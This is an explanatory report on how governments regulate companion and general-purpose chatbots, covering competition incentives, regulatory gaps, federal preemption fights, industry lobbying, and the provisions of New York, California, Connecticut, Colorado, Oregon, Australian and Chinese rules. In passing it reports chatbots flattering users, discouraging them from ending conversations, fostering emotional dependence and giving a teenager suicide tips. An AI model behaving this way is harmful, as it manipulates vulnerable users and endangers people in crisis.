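The protests don't show that the warm versions were good for the people who wanted them back. Someone might grieve for a chatbot that helped them through a bad year, or for one that had replaced their friends. The distress is real either way, and a sudden change can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Announcing a change early and phasing it in would probably help, although that leaves a risky model in use for longer.

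Complaints about the April 2025 update showed that users don't always want more warmth. But people who had formed an attachment to GPT-4o had something personal to lose. Because that attachment builds over time, a problem is easier to fix before release than a year later.

### The competition problem

Competition can make safeguards costly even if every company would prefer to have them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. If both have equally strict safeguards, each earns $10 billion. If only one loosens its safeguards, its chatbot becomes more appealing and takes $5 billion of business from the other. Loosening also costs a company an average of $2 billion in lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

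| | B keeps strict safeguards | B loosens safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict safeguards** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 13 |
| **A loosens safeguards** | A earns 13, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A earns more by loosening whether B stays strict (13 rather than 10) or loosens too (8 rather than 5). B faces the same choice, so both loosen and earn 8, although both would have earned 10 by staying strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. However large the harm to users is, it affects the result only through the $2 billion it costs the company.

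In this example, loosening safeguards is profitable as long as the business it wins is worth more than the lawsuits and lost reputation. If those costs rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, a company that loosened would earn $9 billion instead of $10 billion if its rival stayed strict, and $4 billion instead of $5 billion if its rival loosened too. Both would then stay strict. An enforceable rule that bound both companies could have the same effect, because neither would have to worry about losing customers to a looser rival.

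OpenAI seems to have seen its situation in roughly these terms. In the Code Orange, Turley described both strong competition and a safer model that users didn't like enough. But the table assumes that customers prefer the looser product. Parents, schools and employers may prefer a stricter one, and if enough of them do, companies will gain business by adding safeguards. Competition also discourages safeguards less when users barely notice them. A company would probably lose few customers by responding better to suicidal messages, but it may lose many by making its chatbot less affectionate or having it let people go when they say goodbye.

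## Why has regulation trailed the products?

In the United States, regulation has trailed chatbots mainly because no agency was clearly responsible for them and Congress passed no law to change that. The speed of technological change explains only part of the delay, since New York, California and Australia adopted rules within about a year after lawsuits over teenage deaths drew attention to companion chatbots. Most governments took far longer to act on social media.

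### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave the classic account of why technologies are hard to control. He argued that early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

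Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in gasoline. Later the damage was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

The first half of the dilemma fits chatbots fairly well. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, few people expected that hundreds of millions would use it and that many would confide in it. But OpenAI could have used Gretchen Krueger's 2020 tests of the model behind Replika to foresee some of the danger.

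The second half fits less well, because a company can change a chatbot for everyone almost overnight, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Users' habits and attachments are harder to change, as the later backlash over GPT-4o's removal showed. Fraser and colleagues think that companion chatbots, unlike social media, are not yet fully entrenched, which gives legislators a short time to shape them. Legislators may have even less time with ChatGPT, because so many people already use it.

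Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Chatbots are easy to fix, but their rarer mistakes can be hard to discover, especially for outsiders without the company's records.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks Collingridge drew too sharp a line between knowing nothing about a technology's effects and learning about them too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted the effects of the car in 1908. Legislators considering chatbots were in a similar position. They had no trials of long-term use, but they could learn from Replika and twenty years of social media.

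### The pacing problem

The "pacing problem" is about speed, whereas Collingridge's argument would hold even if technology changed slowly. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some technologies therefore fall under outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight. The writer Larry Downes had similarly written in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". According to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Downes mostly welcomed this because he liked what technology was doing.

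Rules can become outdated even when legislators know that the facts will change. Marchant's example is American law on ozone pollution, in which Congress tied cleanup deadlines and duties to one ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard (summarized in the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Marchant's remedies include expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews, faster rulemaking, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions.

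The two accounts point to different remedies. Legislators should act faster if speed is the problem, but if the problem is ignorance, acting faster may only produce a law aimed at the wrong thing. California's SB 243 illustrates both accounts. Legislators acted quickly, but the governor signed the bill three months before the large French trial on loneliness began. Its drafters relied mainly on individual tragedies, which suggested what to do about a suicidal user but offered much less guidance on ordinary emotional reliance.

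In the same introduction, Andrew Askland argues that, for most technologies, lawmakers should not wait until a product is nearly ready for sale before regulating it. He says that lawmakers who follow a technology from the start learn about it more easily and can influence its design before it becomes "locked in". This advice is hard to apply to chatbots, because legislators are always dealing with a product that is already on the market and still in development.

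### Between legal categories

Neither account explains why existing agencies did so little with the powers they already had. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) argues that companion chatbots fall between the categories those agencies use. The chatbots affect mental health but are not classified as medical devices. They can encourage dependency, as social media can, but are not regulated as social media. Companies sell them as consumer subscriptions, but rules written for ordinary products fit them poorly.

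The medical gap comes from how American law defines a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and it judges intent largely by the maker's claims. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also generally leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, such as apps for relaxation or managing stress. According to Eom and colleagues, regulators often treat companion chatbots as wellness apps, which assumes that the risk is low.

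A company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression may need the FDA's permission to sell it, while a company that promises only companionship or general help probably doesn't, even if its chatbot talks to far more depressed people. The FDA has a good reason to look at claims, because otherwise it might have to review every diary, novel and search engine that a depressed person uses. But a chatbot maker's promises are a poor guide to what people use the product for.

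The European Union's newer law had a similar problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The act sorts AI systems largely by their use and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companionship was not on the high-risk list. Fraser and colleagues say companion chatbots therefore counted as "low-risk" and faced only the basic transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling people they are dealing with a machine.

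That is slightly too strong, because the act also bans some AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. But a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the likely harm, which is difficult when each message looks innocent. Eom and colleagues argue that the drafters of the act as a whole had task-based systems in mind, which do damage through particular decisions, such as rejecting a loan. A companion chatbot may do damage over weeks or months, with no single decision to review.

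Social media law doesn't fit well either. It mostly concerns what people post and whom they can reach, while a chatbot conversation is private and the company's own software writes half of it. Moderators can't rely on other users to report a harmful reply, because no other user sees it.

Eom and colleagues also interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, who said nobody seemed to be accountable when something went wrong. They wanted neither a ban nor a free market. The researchers recruited them from Reddit groups for AI companions, so the sample is unlikely to represent people who had a bad experience and left. But the answers suggest that even some committed users don't see regulation as a threat.

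General rules on negligence and deceptive business practices still apply to companies that fall between regulatory categories, but courts and agencies usually use them after someone has been hurt. No agency had the specific job of checking chatbots beforehand.

### Free speech and cautious drafting

American legislators trying to fill these gaps must also consider the First Amendment. Courts have not settled how far it protects a chatbot's replies. If the replies count as protected speech, a law that restricts them because of their content would normally have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

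Regulation is harder to defend in court when evidence of harm arrives late. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies California cited showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. A state that banned affectionate chatbots for teenagers could face the same objection. The best trials studied adults and found small effects on loneliness.

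Legislators can more easily defend in court a requirement to disclose a fact, such as that the user is talking to software, than a ban on a kind of conversation. Limits on sexual content for minors also have firmer legal support than limits on how friendly a chatbot can be, because in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. These differences may be one reason the first chatbot laws concentrate on disclosures, suicide and sex. Emotional reliance is harder to define, and a judge may well ask how it differs from fondness for a character in a novel.

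Caution can improve a law, since a narrow rule that survives in court protects people better than a broad one that a judge blocks before it takes effect. But outsiders struggle to tell whether a sponsor narrowed a bill to satisfy judges or companies, because the same edit often satisfies both.

### Congress and the fight over preemption

Congress could have settled many of these questions with one statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one on chatbot safety. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in both chambers to regulate AI or help the industry grow, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Chatbots are a small part of that agenda. Early in the year, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking three federal proposals on chatbots and 98 bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026).

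Much of the federal debate has been about whether states should be allowed to regulate at all. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has come up repeatedly since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | The House votes for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans look for another bill that could carry similar language | Congress leaves it out of the annual defense bill |
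| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | State laws remain in force unless a court blocks them |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a three-year preemption | Not law by early December 2026 |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the second attempt months after the Senate had rejected the first by a wide margin. The executive order followed within weeks. It tells the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to *AI Chatbot Regulation*, a guide from the American law firm Baker Botts. The order also asks White House advisers to propose a federal law that would displace state rules, except those on child safety. That exemption would give some protection to chatbot laws for minors, but less to the parts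 that cover adults.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal move to preempt them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Still, a legislator may hesitate to spend a session on a bill that the federal government has promised to fight.

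The June 2026 draft is the most serious attempt of the four because it has a sponsor from each party and a time limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports an AI safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about advanced AI. Its effect on chatbot users depends on which state laws it would displace, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws related to AI development. That would probably include a rule on how companies train a model, but it might not include a rule on what an app must do when a user mentions suicide. The two could be hard to separate, because companies build some of their crisis responses into the model itself. Three years is also a long time for this product, since at its recent pace OpenAI would change ChatGPT's main model about eighteen times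 in that period.

The companies' case for preemption is stronger than critics sometimes admit. A chatbot works the same way in every state, and complying with fifty definitions of "companion" would be expensive, particularly for small developers. Even some people who favor regulation dislike a patchwork of state laws. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that the country can't have a patchwork, but that an alternative could take 10 or 20 years (Myrow, 2024, *California lawmakers say they expect to set the pace for AI rules*).

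The main disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. A federal minimum standard would give every user some protection and let states add more. A federal maximum would end the patchwork, but a weak one would reduce protection for users in stricter states. A moratorium with no federal standard would leave only general law, which is why the ten-year version was so hard to defend. Both sides also have a reason to hold out, since preemption is the most valuable concession supporters of state laws can offer industry in return for a strong federal rule.

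Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that lawsuits could push Congress to set standards before judges do so case by case. The November elections may also add to the pressure for a deal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains but thinks those gains could bring a federal standard. That is possible, but far from certain after eighteen months of failed attempts.

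### Lobbying over state bills

With Congress deadlocked, companies turned to lobbying state legislatures. In California in 2025, industry groups lobbied on both SB 243 and AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which the governor vetoed. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year. Two others spent $100,000 between them. Those totals cover many bills and leave out the final months, when the lobbying was probably heaviest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 1064, said she had never seen an entity hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

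According to Governing, SB 243 passed in a considerably narrower form than the original and lost some supporters along the way. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, though the sponsor may also have worried about the courts or lacked votes.

By March 2026 a more organized effort seemed to be under way. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho and found that all six closely followed a new Oregon law, with similar changes that favored companies:

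- Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from Google and Meta. Georgia's did not.
- They limited when injured people could sue. Under the most restrictive versions, only the state attorney general could enforce the law.
- They narrowed the cases in which a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account.

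The first change matters most for the gap between companion and general-purpose chatbots. Many people meet a chatbot inside a search engine or a messaging app, and being part of another product does not make it safer for a teenager in a crisis. The second change could leave a good rule unenforced. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff and money to handle enforcement alone.

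Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions.

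Similar wording doesn't prove that a company wrote the bills, because legislators often copy one another. Supporters of tougher rules do it too. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal group, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry pressure. We still need to explain why so many of the bills departed from Oregon's law in the same direction. Google's public support and its suggested edits make its influence likely, but they don't show who wrote the first draft.

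The industry also defended some of its wording on privacy grounds. Bagchi said a company can't verify that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy, and he objected that even Hawaii's version might force companies to check ages or collect more data. The privacy concern is real, but it doesn't justify exempting a chatbot just because it is part of another app.

Google does support some new rules. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it says federal law should require several protections for minors, including statements that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a procedure for pausing and redirecting conversations about self-harm. These measures are useful, but a large company could adopt most of them without changing its business much.

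For AI in general, Google proposes that an industry-based body, overseen by a federal agency, govern the most advanced models, while existing law covers less capable systems in wide use. Frazier and Walker (2026) discuss the plan on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast; Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets the company influence which harms lawmakers regard as exceptional and which as familiar. The objection has some force for chatbots, because they fell between the categories of existing law. But Google's proposals for minors show that it accepts at least some exceptions.

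Lobbying has since spread well beyond one company. Axios reported in March that technology companies were sending lobbyists to statehouses at unprecedented rates and that political groups favoring lighter regulation were spending record amounts against candidates who wanted tougher rules. This spending probably slows or weakens some bills, but states have still passed laws.

### Whether regulation was really slow

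How slow regulation looks depends on the starting point. The first enforceable rules came five years after Krueger's 2020 tests of Replika's model and three years after ChatGPT's release. But Senator Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI in October 2024. Setzer, who was 14, had killed himself after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues measure from when governments began to treat companion chatbots as a serious danger, and by that measure they are right to call the response unusually rapid. Within six months, they write, a supposedly low-risk product had become one of the few uses of AI to attract decisive regulation in several places.

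Other states followed quickly. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026, and the total reached 16 by the end of July. The June list includes Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska, which are four of the six states in Transformer's report. Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee.

Regulation of social media took much longer. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but no state required parents' consent for a minor's account until Utah passed a law in 2023. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a duty of care toward minors, but the bill lapsed without a House vote. That history probably helped chatbot bills. Gedye said in 2024 that California lawmakers did not want to wait too long, as they had with privacy and social media. Padilla says in Tech Policy Press'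 *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that California may have an obligation to set standards that influence the rest of the country.

Chatbot cases were also easier for legislators to understand, because a transcript in which a machine discusses suicide with a child is more direct evidence than a statistical link between scrolling and depression. Australia could move fast because it already had an online safety regulator with the power to require and enforce industry codes, so it did not have to create an agency or pass a new statute. The United States has no federal equivalent, which supports the view that missing institutions explain the lag better than the speed of technology does.

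But the laws that passed quickly were also limited. Fraser and colleagues think these laws focus too much on particular harms and do too little about the power companies gain over people who depend on their products. A weak law can also delay a better one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that the bills with exemptions would be "cementing the status quo", because legislators would feel they had solved the problem. If he is right, early state rules could become as hard to change as the technology in Collingridge's dilemma.

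## What do the rules enacted so far require?

American chatbot laws mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to help. Two laws signed in September and October 2026 go much further for children. California will make companies assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it, and New York will ban features such as flattery and simulated emotion. Neither law was in force by early December.

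*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had laws aimed at companion chatbots by September. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Longer lists, such as the sixteen states counted earlier, probably include laws on chatbots that offer therapy.

### The first two laws

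New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. The table compares *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) with California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York's first law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, which remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters | Systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
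| AI notice | To everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | To everyone, if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; always to known minors, with a break reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and referral to a crisis service | A published protocol to prevent content on suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service |
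| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Reporting | None | Annual reports from July 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws forbid a company to offer its chatbot without a crisis protocol, but neither specifies how well the protocol must work, so a company could have a sensible one that often fails. Liao and colleagues began their tests six months after New York's law took effect, and the companion apps still seldom offered a crisis referral to simulated users with a suicide plan. Those users were Singaporean, so the apps may behave differently in New York. A similar result there would give the attorney general good reason to investigate.

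The notices will reach fewer people than a reader of the table might expect. California requires one for adults only if they could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, and most people who open ChatGPT know it is an AI. Repeat notices are required only every three hours, so a typical participant in the trial by MIT and OpenAI would never have seen one.

California requires companies to report annually how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, but the number will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have a chatbot that is good at recognizing distress, or it may just have many distressed users. The law doesn't require companies to report how many conversations warranted a referral, and it bars them from including anything in the report beyond the listed items.

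The New York and California laws differ most in who can enforce them. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California also lets injured people sue on their own. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But they must show that a violation injured them, which is easier if the company had no protocol than if it had one that missed the danger.

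### Whether ChatGPT is covered

Both laws exempt ordinary work tools but define them differently. California exempts a bot that is "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. New York exempts any system that is "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance.

Whether California's SB 243 exempts a chatbot as a productivity tool depends on how people actually use it. Many people use ChatGPT for emotional support, so OpenAI could hardly claim that they use it only for productivity. The law's main definition also depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot covered by the law. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) likewise think the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

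Under New York's wording, the maker's intentions and advertising matter more. OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets ChatGPT mainly to help people write, code and find information, even if millions of them also confide in it. The state could reply that OpenAI also designed ChatGPT's memory and friendly personalities. But the word "primarily" helps OpenAI, because a product can have a secondary use as a companion and still be exempt. To meet the definition, ChatGPT would also have to ask unprompted questions about emotions.

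A court could well find it a close question whether New York's exemption covers general-purpose chatbots. Most emotional use happens on these chatbots, so the exemption could leave out much of the use that prompted the law.

Later laws leave less room for this argument. Colorado's law covers AI systems that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The law's main definition doesn't use the word "companion". Connecticut exempts a workplace chatbot only if people use it solely for the listed purposes and its maker does not market it as a companion.

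### Connecticut and Oregon

Lawyers have described Connecticut's rule for minors as unusually strict. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote on May 7 that companies could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that it was "capable of" encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or certain other dangers. Almost any language model would fail that standard, including the best performers in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

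Connecticut's law, enacted on May 27 according to the law firm Hunton, is more lenient. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets a company offer a companion to a user it knows or has reason to believe is a minor if the company has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. The foreseeability test that Tobey and colleagues were still describing in September appears to come from an earlier version of the bill.

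The change matters because a foreseeability test depends on what a chatbot could do, while an industry standard depends on what other companies do to prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own tests and grading instructions, so it isn't obvious which standard a court would use. If most companies did little, one of them might comply by doing equally little. If the industry agrees on good tests, the standard could become stricter over time without an amendment to the law.

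Connecticut's crisis rules cover imminent violence as well as suicide and self-harm. Companies must detect warning signs with "evidence-based methods". If a user shows warning signs again after a first referral, the next referral must reflect "clinical best practices and expertise". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law does not define either phrase, so companies may not know which tools or clinical advice would meet the requirements.

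Oregon has a similar standard for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Companies must use clinical best practices to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides. This is a useful addition to the earlier laws, which a chatbot could satisfy by repeating the same hotline number. It also applies in long conversations, where chatbots tend to be weakest. Connecticut's final text refers to clinical practice in the same words, although Tobey and colleagues present Oregon's reference as nearly unique.

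A clinical standard is only as precise as the agreement among clinicians, and those who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI were far from full agreement. A company that consulted psychiatrists and recorded their reasons could probably defend its approach even if other psychiatrists disagreed, which would be much harder for a company that had consulted nobody.

Connecticut also exempts a company that supplies a model to another business without controlling how that business uses it. The duties therefore fall on the companion app's maker, which writes the chatbot's instructions and runs the product. But the developer may know more about the model's faults, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

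### Colorado's duty to estimate age

In most states, the rules for minors apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by not finding out how old its users are. Colorado's law, which was signed on May 29, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, addresses this by requiring companies to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods.

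If a company knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or rewards for using the chatbot. It must take technically feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The words "technically feasible" help companies, since no one can yet guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular kind of statement. Companies must also report to the attorney general each year on their crisis protocols.

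The attorney general released draft rules on August 11. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California. California's proposed regulations, written for its social media law, allow estimates from facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Under these regulations, a user's own statement of age is not enough.

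The legislature's summary of Colorado's law gives no deadline for estimating a user's age. This could matter because OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks.

### California's Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The law is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

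The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT too. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that bars minors must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

Starting July 1, 2027, the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit children to complete a written risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize the company's test results for physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must also describe the company's methods and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests.

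A modification counts as substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. Each of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's main model in 2026 would probably have required an assessment. The law allows one assessment to cover a group of comparable chatbots.

The law requires a company to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, but sets no threshold that the chatbot must pass. The company does not need the state's permission to release the chatbot and does not have to send the state its assessment. An independent auditor must check compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. A company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers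 of companion apps, even though their products did worst in outside tests.

For children, Adam's Law also requires these default settings, which only a parent with a linked account can change:

- No memory of past conversations, with some exceptions.
- No push notifications.
- A limit of one hour per session.
- A limit of two hours per day across the company's chatbots.

The time limits should reduce the heaviest use. They may do less about attachment, since signs of dependency appeared in the British trial after much lighter use.

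Other provisions deal with attachment more directly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. They must also stop it from discouraging breaks. That requirement plainly covers some of the replies De Freitas and colleagues tested, such as "No, you're not going". It is less clear whether the requirement covers a chatbot saying it has one more thing to mention, the reply that kept people talking longest.

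If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The crisis rules are therefore more flexible than Lecher suggests in reporting that companies will have to alert parents. The choice could help a child who is afraid of a parent. But a company may also choose the crisis line because it is easier, and the parent might then learn of the danger too late. The law does require the company to notify a parent afterward, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

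Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can sue over violations of the crisis rules, default settings and limits on chatbot behavior. They cannot sue just because a company skipped its risk assessment, so enforcing that duty falls to prosecutors. Unlike SB 243, the new law gives families no minimum payment, and they can recover for emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress.

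An earlier version would have created a general duty not to pose an unreasonable risk to minors, according to CalMatters (2026), but the legislature removed that duty. The final version repeals SB 243's special protections for known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements do not begin until July 1. For those six months, neither law appears to require break reminders for children or measures against sexual content. SB 243's crisis protocol and its notice for users who could be misled remain in force.

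### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. It leaves the first law in place but covers far more chatbots when minors use them. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a covered chatbot as any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT can respond on almost any topic, so OpenAI could not use the argument available to it under the first law.

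S9051B prohibits twelve "unsafe" features. Some are obviously dangerous, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or producing sexual content. Others are common in ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions, present statements as its personal opinions, flatter the user, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. A homework helper that calls itself the student's tutor might break the rule on relationships, and ChatGPT could break the rule on opinions when it names a favorite color.

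New York's law leaves less room for mistakes than California's Adam's Law. California requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, so a company could comply even if its chatbot sometimes flatters a child. New York prohibits the feature itself and has no similar allowance for reasonable efforts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that teenagers in New York receive a million replies a day and one in 10,000 contains flattery. If a court treated each of those 100 replies as a separate violation, the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation would total $2.5 million a day. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might count them differently.

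In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In the same article, Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest in the country on children's AI safety. Both may be right, since the law's breadth makes it strong but also hard to apply. That breadth could also make the law easier to challenge under the First Amendment.

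New York's restriction on memory could prevent a useful safeguard. A chatbot talking with a minor is not allowed to use information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier chats rely on such information, and the law contains no clear exception for them. California's restriction allows companies to use information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can write rules to carry out the law, but it is uncertain whether those rules could create an exception that the statute lacks.

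Companies can keep these features for adults, but only after checking users' ages by an approved method. They may accept a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous. They must delete the age data afterward. Only the attorney general can sue. The state can seek penalties and can also ask a court to order a company to give up its profits or destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

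The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this leaves companies little time to prepare. A company that is not ready to check ages could comply by removing the prohibited features for everyone in New York.

### Rules outside the United States

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner can enforce. Since March 2026, its codes on age-restricted material have required services to assess the risk that children will encounter sexual content or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Riskier services must have stronger protections, such as age assurance. The commissioner can require companies to report on what they are doing, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes concentrate on harmful content,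 so they address sexual roleplay better than emotional reliance, which can develop through messages the codes allow.

China has gone further in regulating the relationship between users and chatbots. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to assess the safety of such a service when they launched it and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. China issued final measures in April 2026, and they took effect in July.

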